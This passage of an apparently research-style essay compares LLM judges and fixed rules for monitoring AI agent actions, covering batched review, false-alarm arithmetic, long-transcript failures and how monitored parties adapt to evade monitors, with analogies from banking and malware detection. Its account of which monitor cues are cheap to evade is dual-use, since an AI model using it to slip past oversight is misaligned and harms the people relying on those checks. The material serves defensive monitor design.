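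Opus 4.8 could still partly distinguish the sequences when its score was zero. The judges also estimated the probability of an error, and the AUROC of Opus's estimates in the shop fell from 0.9995 at one action to 0.786 at eight, so a higher threshold for long sequences would have recovered some of the loss. In AppWorld, Han and colleagues used other tasks to choose a separate threshold for each length. Opus's informedness then fell only from 0.672 to 0.586, which is within the margin of error, so most of its decline there came from a threshold that was too strict for longer reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol still fell from 0.652 to 0.360 after the same correction.

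### The missing results

The longer reviews also gave the judge fewer results to work from. When it reviewed only the last action, the earlier ones had already run and their results were in the record, but when it reviewed eight at once, none of the eight had run yet. Suppose an agent looks up an order and then exchanges an item in it. A judge that reviews both steps together can't check whether the item was in the order.

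The median shop prompt therefore shrank from 4,927 tokens for one action to 3,264 for eight. The judge had more information when it reviewed one action, so having less information does not explain its better performance there.

The judges were instructed never to treat a missing result as evidence of an error, but they increasingly rejected long sequences for lack of evidence. In a separate test, Llama could also decline to decide. It did so for 19 of the 31 correct eight-action shop sequences, citing a missing result in 18 of them.

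Han and colleagues then replayed the correct sequences, recorded what each earlier action returned, and gave Llama the results. The table shows the effect in the shop.

| Actions reviewed | Correct sequences rejected, results missing | Correct sequences rejected, results restored | Informedness, results missing | Informedness, results restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 0.346 | 0.346 |
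| 2 | 19% | 16% | 0.602 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 55% | 26% | 0.347 | 0.542 |
| 5 | 81% | 29% | 0.108 | 0.450 |
| 8 | 94% | 29% | 0.035 | 0.490 |

Missing information caused most of the decline in the shop. Prompt length doesn't explain it, because Llama still rejected 97% of the correct sequences when filler made the eight-action prompts as long as the one-action prompts.

### What remains after the correction

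With the results restored, the gap in informedness between two and eight shop actions shrank from 0.567 to 0.109. The remaining gap comes from very few cases. Llama rejected 5 of the 31 correct sequences at length two and 9 at length eight, but it caught slightly more of the faulty ones at length eight. It did better with eight actions and their results than with a single action.

The evidence from AppWorld is stronger because it includes 200 correct sequences. Restoring the results raised informedness from 0.185 to 0.349 when the judge reviewed eight actions at once, still well below the 0.501 for one action. However, 44% of the restored results were empty because many of the apps' functions return nothing. Han and colleagues could not identify the cause of the remaining decline. Having to approve more actions at once may make a judge stricter, but the only judge in this test was Llama,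 a 2024 model. Han and colleagues did not restore the results for Opus 4.8, so it is unknown how much of its drop in informedness from 0.953 to zero was due to the missing results.

Training can also make up for missing results. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on labelled sequences of every length and tested it on new shop tasks. At eight actions, training raised its informedness from zero to 0.625 without restoring any results. The sequences therefore contained enough information for a useful judgment, but the untrained judges rejected almost everything because of the gaps.

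This counts in favour of learned classifiers, with two reservations. A version trained only on one and two actions scored 0.040 on eight, so the training has to cover the numbers of actions the monitor will review at once. The same program also produced the faulty writes for both training and testing, so the classifier may only have learned to recognise that program's errors.

A deployed judge can't receive the real results of actions that haven't run. Han and colleagues had a small model predict the results, which raised informedness from 0.108 to 0.299 when the judge reviewed five actions at once. At eight actions, the predictions helped no more than filler did, because only 6.5% of the predicted values were right. Running the actions in a sealed copy of the workspace, as Wu and colleagues did with Caper, would provide real results.

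Another option is to review a batch but give a verdict on each action. The agent can then run the actions before the first rejection and resubmit the rest with the new results. Han and colleagues calculate that, with Llama as the reviewer and batches of eight, the agent could run 52% of the correct shop actions this way, compared with 6% if one rejection blocked the whole batch. Either way, 1.5% of faulty writes would get through.

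### Suspicion of long transcripts

A monitor that reads a transcript afterwards can see the results of all the actions, but it may still do worse on longer transcripts. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, on transcripts of an agent paying what a user owes to friends. They lengthened the transcripts with harmless email and file searches, sometimes to more than 50,000 tokens. The monitors rated each transcript's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the average ratings of malicious and harmless transcripts almost disappeared at the greatest length. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated the harmless transcripts as more suspicious than the malicious ones.

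Splitting the job into two calls helped. The first extracted the relevant facts from the full transcript, and the second rated only those facts. The difference in ratings was then above 1.5 points for most of the four kinds of violation, even in the longest transcripts.

The second call had different instructions as well as a shorter input, so the short input may not be the only reason it did better. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, while the standard monitor had to look for anything suspicious. The standard monitor's prompt stated that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, although one of the violations was spending from a budget the user had ruled out. The added searches may also have raised suspicion by themselves, since an agent that keeps reading unrelated emails before making a payment is behaving oddly.

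Long transcripts can also cause the opposite error. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. The effect of length also depends on the model. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns and found that two were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that their short-session results did not predict.

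### How false alarms add up

Reviewing a run in small pieces avoids very long inputs but gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of safe steps, and its errors are independent, the share of safe runs of *n* steps with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a monitor has a 2% false-positive rate per step and its errors are independent, it will flag about 64% of safe 50-step runs at least once (1 − 0.98^50). To flag only 2% of safe runs, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.04% per step.

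Suppose the same monitor catches 90% of unsafe actions, so its informedness on single actions is 0.88. If an unsafe run contains one unsafe action among its 50, the monitor flags 96% of unsafe runs and 64% of safe ones, so its informedness on whole runs is only 0.33. In some of the unsafe runs it flags, it misses the unsafe action and flags only harmless ones. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. A monitor built from 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the runs in which an agent went rogue, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong.

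Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that misunderstands the user's request may flag many steps in one run and none in the next, so false alarms affect fewer runs than they would if errors were independent. Han and colleagues estimated this effect for runs of eight correct shop actions, using sequences that an agent had drafted itself. Llama rejected 9.2% of these actions when it reviewed one at a time. At that rate, independent errors would stop 54% of safe runs, but errors with the correlation estimated from the other shop data would stop 32%. A single review of all eight actions would stop 28%, so batching produced slightly fewer false alarms in this case.

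Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, compared the two approaches on written reasoning. Eight LLM monitors looked for errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to physics problems. They either read the whole solution or judged each step after seeing only the earlier ones, in which case one flagged step was enough to flag the solution. Average informedness was 0.27 for whole solutions and 0.23 for the step-by-step method. False alarms with the step-by-step method ranged from 3% of correct solutions for Claude Fable 5 to 82% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

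Yeadon and colleagues warn that false alarms accumulate over steps, but their averages suggest that this didn't cause the difference. DeepSeek flagged 92% of correct solutions when it read them whole, and the average false-positive rate works out to about 35% for both methods. The step-by-step monitors did worse because they missed more errors. They also had less information, since they judged each step without seeing later steps or the final answer.

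With a false-positive rate of 2% per step, a run of 50 safe steps produces one false flag on average, whether or not the errors are independent. One false flag per run is tolerable if a flag only makes the agent retry, as in Claude Code, but not if it ends the run or calls a person.

### What a fair test must hold fixed

To show that a monitor succeeds because it ignores information, a test has to compare two versions of the monitor that differ only in whether they receive the earlier part of the record. Both versions need to review the same action, including any error in it, and answer the same question. They also need the same number of chances to flag a run, and thresholds that give them the same false-positive rate on whole safe runs. A third version should receive filler of the same length in place of the earlier record, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of its length.

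In Han and colleagues' experiment, the one-action judge could still read everything that had happened before, so it was not a test of this kind. They varied how much the judge had to approve and, until they restored the results, how much information it had. Pramod and colleagues' comparison comes closer because it varied only how much of the record the monitor saw. The monitor with the full record did better on planted instructions.

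## Fixed rules against LLM judges

A fixed rule ignores far more information than an LLM judge with a shortened transcript. Even when the judge sees only one action, it can draw on everything it learned in pretraining, while the rule uses only the facts its author chose. Fast-and-frugal trees are a useful example of such rules because psychologists have worked out how their structure affects misses and false positives.

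### A tree for agent actions

A tree for an agent's actions could ask three questions:

1. Can the action be undone?
2. Does it leave the trusted environment, for example by sending data to an outside server?
3. Did the user name it?

The worrying answers to the three questions are no, yes and no, in that order. Each of the first two questions has one exit. Either a worrying answer immediately flags the action, or a reassuring answer immediately allows it. The other answer sends the action to the next question. The last question has both exits, so it decides all the remaining cases. With the questions in this order, there are four possible trees.

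The error rates below come from invented figures. Among unsafe actions, 80% can't be undone, 70% leave the trusted environment and 60% are ones the user did not name. Among safe actions, these shares are 10%, 20% and 30%. The three properties are independent within each group.

| Exit at question 1 | Exit at question 2 | What the tree flags | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
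| Flag | Flag | Any worrying answer | 2.4% | 49.6% | 0.48 |
| Flag | Allow | Irreversible actions, and unnamed ones that leave | 11.6% | 15.4% | 0.73 |
| Allow | Flag | Irreversible actions that also leave or are unnamed | 29.6% | 4.4% | 0.66 |
| Allow | Allow | Only actions with three worrying answers | 66.4% | 0.6% | 0.33 |

In the earlier example, the agent deletes branches on a company server after a vague request. The deletion is hard to undo, stays inside the company and goes beyond what the user named. The first three trees flag it, but the last one allows it at the second question.

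The false-positive rate falls and the miss rate rises with each row. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011) proved in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* that this ordering doesn't depend on the data. If the first exit is "flag", the tree flags every irreversible action. If the first exit is "allow", it can flag only irreversible actions. The first tree therefore flags everything the second does, whatever the later questions are. The same argument applies to the first exit at which any two trees differ, so a single early "flag" exit outweighs any number of later ones.

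The order of the questions affects accuracy too. If the first question in the second row's tree were whether the user named the action, the tree's informedness would drop from 0.73 to 0.51. The order makes no difference in the top and bottom rows, whose trees are equivalent to tallying with thresholds of one and three warning signs, respectively.

An operator can choose the exits by weighing how bad a miss is against how bad a false flag is. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the bottom tree has the lowest expected loss if a miss is about 180 to 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. Below that range, flagging nothing has a lower expected loss. The second tree has the highest informedness, but it has the lowest expected loss only if a miss is about 6,100 to 37,000 times as bad.

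Hospital doctors have used a tree with the exits in the second row to decide which patients with chest pain need coronary care. In data on 89 patients, the tree missed no one who needed that care. A tree that flagged every patient with any worrying answer also missed no one, but its false-positive rate works out to about 87%, compared with 47% for the doctors' tree.

Trees also need little data, because the designer only has to put the questions in a reasonable order. In simulations by Luan and colleagues, a statistical model that estimated every average and correlation needed about 200 cases to outperform them. But that model used no shrinkage, so it was a weak comparison when data were scarce. *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (2018) found that trees usually came closer to catching every case with no false alarms than random forests, logistic regression and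 support vector machines did. Its tests included predicting software defects with data ordered by release.

A broader comparison by Martignon and colleagues in 2008, covering 30 datasets, was less favourable to trees. With small training sets, the best tree was right 75% of the time and the best standard model 76%. With large training sets, the figures were 78% and 82%.

### Vehicles at a checkpoint

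In *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016) built a decision tree for a problem that resembles monitoring. Soldiers in Afghanistan had to decide quickly whether an approaching vehicle was a suicide attack, when almost none were. The tree first classifies any vehicle with more than one occupant as not hostile. If there is only one occupant, it classifies the vehicle as hostile if the driver disobeys signals to slow down or stop. If the driver obeys, it checks for further warning signs, such as a match with intelligence reports.

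The researchers based the tree on military literature and interviews with experienced personnel, then applied it to 1,060 incident reports from 2004 to 2009. In 1,053 of the incidents, the vehicle was not hostile, but soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians.

| Vehicle | Incidents | Tree's verdict | Actual civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | Not hostile | 183 |
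| One occupant, did not obey | 74 | Hostile | 10 |
| One occupant, obeyed, no further warning sign | 85 | Not hostile | 8 |
| One occupant, obeyed, further warning sign | 4 | Hostile | 3 |

Keller and Katsikopoulos estimate that the tree would have reduced casualties from 204 to 78. This assumes one casualty for each of the 78 vehicles that the tree wrongly calls hostile and none for the other 975. The first assumption may be too pessimistic, since the incidents with those 78 vehicles actually caused 13 casualties. The second is too optimistic, because soldiers would still have had to stop the other vehicles. The 733 incidents that went no further than a warning shot caused 33 casualties, and at that rate the 975 vehicles would have added about 44.

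The tree's miss rate is unknown. The other seven reports describe successful suicide attacks, but they record only one of the tree's cues, the number of occupants. All seven attackers were alone, which fits the tree's first question. Still, seven cases are compatible with up to about 35% of attackers carrying a passenger, and the share could be higher if attackers knew the rule and tried to get around it.

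A classifier trained on these reports could have learned only that vehicles are never hostile or that everyone driving alone is hostile. The experts' knowledge made a more useful rule possible.

The soldiers had relied almost entirely on one cue, whether the vehicle obeyed their signals, and the tree added others. Most of the estimated benefit came from the number of occupants, which the soldiers had apparently not used. The study is therefore not evidence that using fewer cues helps.

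### Knowing what to look for

A comparison in Xu's *The Oversight Gap* also depends on the choice of cue. The paper tested a 20-line program and nine LLM judges on a simulated service that holds several customers' data. A user asks for one of their own details, the assistant replies with a value, and the monitor should block the reply if that value belongs to another customer. In the easiest version, every leaked value is of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address.

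The program blocks any value that isn't on a list of possible values for the requested detail. It blocked every leak and approved every clean reply, so its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 100%. The nine judges averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Guessing would score 50%, so informedness is 1 for the program and about 0.22 for the average judge.

Xu then added a sentence telling the judges to check whether the value was the right kind for the detail requested. For the seven judges tested with and without this sentence, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The judges did not have the program's lists, but they could recognise a mismatch, such as a blood type given for an address, without them.

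The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so these figures do not describe the models of late 2026. The judges also had to give only a verdict, in at most 40 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. Claude Code's judge reasons step by step before it confirms a block.

In a harder version, the leaked value is as plausible as the correct one, so no monitor can detect the leak from the reply alone. Xu gave the judges more information, a rule for comparing values, or both. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

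| What the judge received | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The reply and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The reply and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

The second run repeats the user's request after a change to the other customer's data. If the answer changes, it must depend on that data. When the judges had only the reply, the rule's instruction to imagine the second run did not help. Even when they were given the correct value, they often failed to use it until they were told to compare the reply with it.

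The program therefore had an advantage because its rule specified what to look for, and adding one sentence to a judge's prompt can provide much of that advantage. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly found that a language model applied security policies well when it received structured facts and an explicit policy. A fair test of a fixed rule should compare it with a judge that has the same rule in its instructions.

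Even with the added sentence, the judges were still 16 points behind the program in the easy version. Xu doesn't explain this gap, which could be due to the models' limited ability or another missing instruction.

### When another check is worth adding

A narrow rule misses violations that its author did not anticipate. Adding checks can catch more of them, but each check may also flag harmless cases. *The Oversight Gap* gives a condition for when adding a check improves balanced accuracy.

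Call each part of a reply where a leak could appear a channel. The monitor compares two runs and flags the reply if any channel it watches differs. Let *P* be the share of leaks that appear in the watched channels, and β the chance that none of those channels varies for a harmless reason. The monitor flags a clean reply with probability 1 − β. It misses a leak only if the leak is elsewhere and no watched channel happens to vary, which has probability (1 − *P*)β. Its informedness is therefore

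1 − (1 − *P*)β − (1 − β) = *P*β.

Now add a channel that carries a further share *p* of leaks and varies harmlessly at a rate *q*, independently of the others. Informedness becomes (*P* + *p*)β(1 − *q*), which is an improvement only if

*p*(1 − *q*)/*q* > *P*.

The monitor's existing false positives cancel out. The number of leaks it already covers matters because a new source of false positives reduces the value of all that coverage.

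Suppose a monitor catches 60% of leaks with no false positives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.80. Adding a new channel would cover another 20% of leaks. If that channel varies harmlessly in 30% of cases, the monitor catches only 56% of leaks (0.8 × 0.7), still with no false positives, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.78. If it varies harmlessly in 10% of cases, the monitor catches 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and balanced accuracy rises to 0.86. Adding the channel improves balanced accuracy only if the rate of harmless variation is below 25%.

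Even the second addition could be a mistake in deployment. It raises the share of leaks caught from 60% to 82%, but also raises the false-positive rate from zero to 10%. If 1 in 10,000 replies contains a leak, the addition is worthwhile only if a missed leak is more than about 4,500 times as harmful as a false flag.

The same calculation applies to a rule that flags any action with at least one warning sign, if two conditions hold. The danger in each unsafe action must produce exactly one sign, and all other signs must appear independently and equally often in safe and unsafe actions. If the danger tends to produce several signs, as in the tree above, adding a new sign to the rule helps less because the rule already catches some of the unsafe actions that show it.

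Watching more channels helps only up to a point. If all channels are equally likely to carry a leak and each varies harmlessly 10% of the time, watching nine or ten is best, however many there are. The maximum informedness is then 0.17 with 20 channels in total and 0.03 with 100. An operator can do better by reducing harmless variation, for example by comparing the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording.

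Xu tested a narrow and a broad check by having LLM judges compare two runs. For the narrow check, Xu instructed the judges to compare only the value the user had requested, and for the broad one, to block on any difference.

| Check | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught elsewhere | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

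The narrow check misses almost all leaks outside the channel it watches, while the broad one flags most clean traffic. At these rates, the narrow check has higher informedness if at least 16% of leaks are in the requested value. An operator who has never looked for leaks elsewhere can't know whether the share is that high.

GPT-4o did not follow the broad instruction literally. It flagged only 6% of clean replies and caught 40% of the leaks outside the requested value. Its informedness on those leaks was 0.34, compared with 0.15 for the average judge. It may have judged which differences mattered, which a program that blocks on any difference can't do.

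### Rules that read commands and rules that read records

*AgentTrust* tests fixed rules against newer judges. The system's 170 hand-written rules gave the correct verdict (allow, warn, review or block) for 95.4% of actions in a test set similar to the one its developer had worked with. The paper also reports results on 189 new actions built independently of the rules.

| Monitor | Correct verdicts | Safe actions not simply allowed | Dangerous actions allowed, with or without a warning |
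|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |

No judge beat the rules on correct verdicts in the familiar set, but the rules were worse on every measure in the table for the new actions. Many of those actions did not match the patterns the rules' author had chosen. This is strong evidence against the idea that fixed rules cope better with distribution shift because they have no fitted weights.

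The developer also tried writing more rules for cloud services, using separate examples of the new kinds of action. Accuracy rose to 56%, with large gains where dangerous commands contain distinctive text. It did not change in three categories, including database actions and software package installation. In these categories, safe and dangerous actions can look alike. For example, a command that uploads data may send usage statistics to the team or passwords to an attacker.

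*AgentTrust* concludes that fixed rules, by construction, can't separate safe actions from unsafe ones that look alike. That is true of rules that read only the text of an action, but an LLM judge has the same problem if the two texts are identical. One of the paper's examples is a command that retrieves a stored password, which an engineer may run to fix a fault and a thief may run to steal the password. Any monitor needs information from outside the command to tell these two uses apart.

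A fixed rule can sometimes get that information from the system's records. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four such checks on a simulated airline's customer-service agent. The booking system lets the agent cancel any reservation, even if company policy forbids it. One check looks up the fare, the booking time, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, then blocks the cancellation if the policy doesn't allow it.

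With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the four checks raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds found almost the same gain. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something and accounted for nearly all the improvement. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so a precisely written rule can still be a poor test of what its author cares about. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues consider this result only suggestive because they did not repeat it.

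The study compared the checks with no monitor, so it does not show that a rule is more accurate than a judge. It shows that a fixed rule can work well when the policy is explicit and the relevant facts are in a database. A fixed check also uses much less compute and runs in microseconds. *NOMOS* (2026), which converts written policies into fixed checks, reports that an LLM verifier on the same kind of airline task made 347 calls in 250 simulations and lengthened the simulations by 74% on average.

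Some policies cannot be checked from database facts alone. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking agent and expressed 16 as fixed checks, such as limits on the number of passengers. They initially used an LLM judge for the other four. One of these required the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and whether the customer has confirmed depends on what they meant.

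### Safe actions that are unsafe together

A rule can check all the relevant facts and still combine them badly. An agent may need to read private customer data to answer a question, and to send data to an outside server to publish a report. Either action can be safe by itself, but an agent that does both in one session may leak the customer data.

Tallying works with only these two cues if the threshold is two, but the problem appears once the rule includes other cues. In the invented sessions below, "no backup" means nobody has a copy of the project's files.

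| Session | Reads private data | Sends data out | Deletes files | No backup | Count | Unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Files are lost for good | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Agent reads customer data and deletes backed-up files | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Agent publishes a report from a project without a backup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | No |

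All four sessions have two warning signs, so tallying can't separate them, and no other set of weights can either. Let the weights of the four cues be *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and let *t* be the threshold. Flagging the two unsafe sessions requires *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* to each be at least *t*, so the four weights must add up to at least 2*t*. But allowing the two safe ones requires *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* to each be below *t*, so the same four weights must add up to less than 2*t*.

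A linear classifier on these cues therefore cannot separate these sessions, however much data it has. Neither can a fast-and-frugal tree, because every such tree makes the same decisions as some weighted sum of the cues. A learned classifier can separate them only if it uses interactions between cues, as a polynomial probe does.

A person can also write a fixed rule for the combination, such as flagging outgoing data if the agent has read private data earlier in the session. The monitor then has to remember only whether the agent has read private data. A monitor with no record of earlier actions will not flag either step. Whoever writes the rules also has to anticipate each dangerous combination, and 20 cues form 190 pairs.

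The combined rule will also raise false alarms. If an agent reads a customer's record early in a long session, the rule will flag every later upload, even of unrelated files. Searching each upload for the private data could reduce these false alarms. The search would catch an exact copy but miss a reworded summary of the record, which an LLM judge that reads both texts could recognise.

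## When the monitored party adapts to the monitor

A search for exact copies of private data works well until someone has a reason to evade it. Unlike other kinds of distribution shift, adaptation moves behaviour towards the cases a monitor gets wrong, so past accuracy is weak evidence of future accuracy. A monitor that misses 1% of unsafe actions may soon miss most of them if the monitored party can copy what the missed actions have in common.

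The tests that favour simple rules rarely included subjects that adapted to the rule. German cities did not change in response to a rule that guessed their populations from whether they had an airport, and the airline's customers gained nothing by misleading the rule that predicted whether they would fly again.

Researchers study this problem as strategic classification. In the usual model, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) sets out, a decision maker first chooses a classifier, and the people it classifies then change their features if the benefit outweighs the cost. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) points out that behaviour therefore changes abruptly at the point where the cost equals the benefit, so two people with nearly the same cost can act differently.

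### The cost of changing a cue

One argument for complex monitors is that a rule with few cues is easy to work out, and the monitored party can exploit anything it ignores, as with the narrow checks in the previous section. Keeping the rule secret may not help much, since people who don't know the classifier still try to get a better result, according to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025).

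The opposing argument is that a complex classifier has more inputs to manipulate, and that reassuring inputs can cancel out worrying ones. Suppose a linear classifier gives cue *j* a weight of *w*ⱼ, and changing that cue by one unit costs *c*ⱼ. The lowest cost of reducing the score by *s* is then

*s* × minⱼ (*c*ⱼ / |*w*ⱼ|).

If the other weights stay the same, adding a cue can only reduce what the monitored party must give up to evade the monitor, or leave it unchanged. But the number of cues matters less than whether the monitored party can change any cue with a substantial weight without giving up much of what it wants. A data thief, for example, can easily reword a request but still has to get the data out.

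In an invented example, half of the requests to an agent are malicious, and most of those are attempts to steal data. Suspicious wording appears in 95% of malicious requests and 20% of safe ones. Private data leaves the company in 90% of malicious requests and 30% of safe ones. The two signs are independent among malicious requests and among safe ones. In the last column of the table, every attacker who would benefit from rewording a request has done so.

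| What the monitor flags | Accuracy before adaptation | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious wording (cheap to change) | 88% | 40% |
| Data leaving (costly to change) | 80% | 80% |
| Only requests with both signs | 90% | 47% |
| Requests with either sign | 78% | 73% |

With enough data from before attackers adapt, a learned classifier would flag only requests with both signs, because that is the most accurate rule based on these two cues. Once about 23% of attackers have adapted, it is less accurate than a rule that uses only the sign attackers can't easily remove. Once all of them have, it does worse than a coin toss, since it catches no malicious requests and still flags 6% of safe ones. Flagging requests with either sign is the least accurate rule at first, but it loses only five points of accuracy because attackers who reword their requests still have to send data out.

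Using more cues can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the monitor combines them. The same applies to a monitor that counts warning signs. After the monitored party adapts, this monitor flags an unsafe action only if the signs that are hard to avoid reach the threshold on their own.

Retraining can make matters worse. If the monitor flagged requests only for suspicious wording, attackers would stop using it. That wording would then appear in 20% of safe requests and no malicious ones, so a retrained classifier would treat it as a sign of safety. *The Strategic Perceptron* describes the underlying problem that the learner receives only features people may already have changed. A developer can prevent the reversal by keeping the sign of the wording's weight fixed, as tallying does.

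### Simple and complex rules for banks

Bank regulators have applied both simple and complex rules to firms with strong reasons to adapt. They require banks to hold capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The simple rule, the leverage ratio, divides a bank's capital by its total assets. The more complex risk-weighted ratio does the same but counts safer assets for less. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital, so they benefit from making either ratio look higher.

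Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, compared how well the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio predicted bank failure in the global financial crisis. They used data from the end of 2006 on 116 large banks, 42 of which later failed. With the best threshold for each measure, informedness was about 0.40 for the leverage ratio and 0.22 for the risk-weighted ratio. They chose the thresholds on the same banks, so both figures are optimistic. The risk-weighted ratio was also fairly crude, with only a few categories of risk. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, examined 417 failures and also found that the leverage ratio did better for large banks, though both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

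Adaptation could explain this result. Before the crisis, regulators in most countries set a minimum for the risk-weighted ratio but not for the leverage ratio, so banks had a reason to improve only the risk-weighted ratio. The United States was an exception, and Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio predicted less well there. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compared the two ratios by region for 76 banks. The leverage ratio was the better predictor except in North America, where regulators had also limited leverage and the risk-weighted ratio did better. This fits Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Buckmann and colleagues caution that the regions may also have faced different risks.

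The leverage ratio's success in 2006 therefore doesn't show that it is hard to game, because most of the banks had no regulatory reason to game it. Since then, regulators have introduced a leverage requirement more widely, and banks have responded. In *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, Bassi, Behn and colleagues followed 36 large euro area banks from 2016 to 2021. The banks reduced a type of short-term borrowing by about 12.5% before the end of each quarter, when they had to report their ratios, and by up to 25% before the end of the year. Banks with low leverage ratios made larger cuts.

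Complex rules have done no better when the banks supplied the inputs. From 2007, large German banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Regulators approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so some estimates affected capital while others did not yet. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared estimates for the same firm in the same year and found that those that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. If the estimates had matched actual default rates, the loans under the new rules would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

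The banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, and interest rates seemed to predict defaults better than the official estimates did. A bank saves capital when it understates a borrower's risk in a report but loses income when it charges a risky borrower too little, so the interest rate was costlier to distort. Interest rates might become less informative if regulators started to use them, since banks could, for example, move part of the price of a loan into fees.

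Aikman and colleagues accept that banks may game simple rules, but argue that banks will try to game any rule and that regulators find this harder to detect when the rules are complex. They also point out that a simple approach can use several measures. Their four-question tree caught 82% of the failed banks and wrongly flagged 50% of the survivors, compared with 74% and 35% for the leverage ratio alone. On these figures the tree is less accurate, but they prefer it partly because relying on a single measure invites banks to work around it. Their evidence doesn't test this defence, and their simulations comparing simple and complex capital requirements left out the banks' responses.

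Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2026), in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, present evidence that complex rules can work better than simple ones when banks adapt. They had a language model rank changes to bank rules in 21 countries by strictness and complexity. Changes that were both strict and complex lowered a measure of risk to the financial system by about 22% over two years. The effect of strict but simple changes faded within a year, which they attribute to banks finding ways around them. They call their evidence preliminary, and countries may have chosen complex rules in different circumstances from simple ones.

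Ellis and colleagues also use a broad definition of complexity, which includes the burden of complying with a rule and any new requirement added to existing ones. Separate limits on leverage, risk-weighted capital and funding would count as complex even though each is simple. A bank has to meet all of them, much as an attacker in the example has to avoid both signs when the monitor flags either one. Buckmann and colleagues found that flagging any bank below at least one of three such limits worked best when regulators wanted to catch more than 80% of failures. So the study by Ellis and colleagues may support adding separate limits more than using a single, finely weighted score.

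### Malware classifiers that ignore signs of innocence

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, designed a classifier that accounts for how hard each feature is to change. They examined which features of an earlier malware detector an attacker could easily change without breaking the malicious program. Many are easy to change in only one direction. For example, an attacker can easily make a program open an extra file, but it is hard to stop the program from opening a file it needs.

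They dropped the features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, keeping 8 of 13 categories at least in part. They then coded the rest so that every cheap change raises a feature's value, and trained a classifier whose output can never fall when a feature rises:

if *x*ⱼ ≤ *x*′ⱼ for every feature *j*, then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′).

This property is called monotonicity. If the classifier flags a program, the classifier will still flag it after any combination of the easy changes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the classifier works. Microsoft explains that adding harmless-looking features doesn't help an attacker, who would have to remove malicious ones.

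For each of five dates between 2013 and 2014, the researchers trained on scans from before that date and tested on the scans that came next.

| Classifier | Malware caught | Harmless programs flagged | Malware caught after any cheap changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | 0.9% | No guarantee |
| Monotonic, reduced features | 61.9% | 1.0% | 61.9% or more |

The protection therefore lowered detection by about 13 percentage points on files that nobody had altered to evade these classifiers. The comparison changed both the features and the type of classifier, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the loss. Earlier research that Incer and colleagues cite found that an attacker who knew a similar ordinary classifier needed to change only about five features on average to evade it.

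The guarantee follows from the classifier's design, and it depends on Incer and colleagues' judgement of which changes are hard for an attacker to make. They did not have anyone attack the classifier. They expect that an attacker could, with some effort, often replace a feature they kept.

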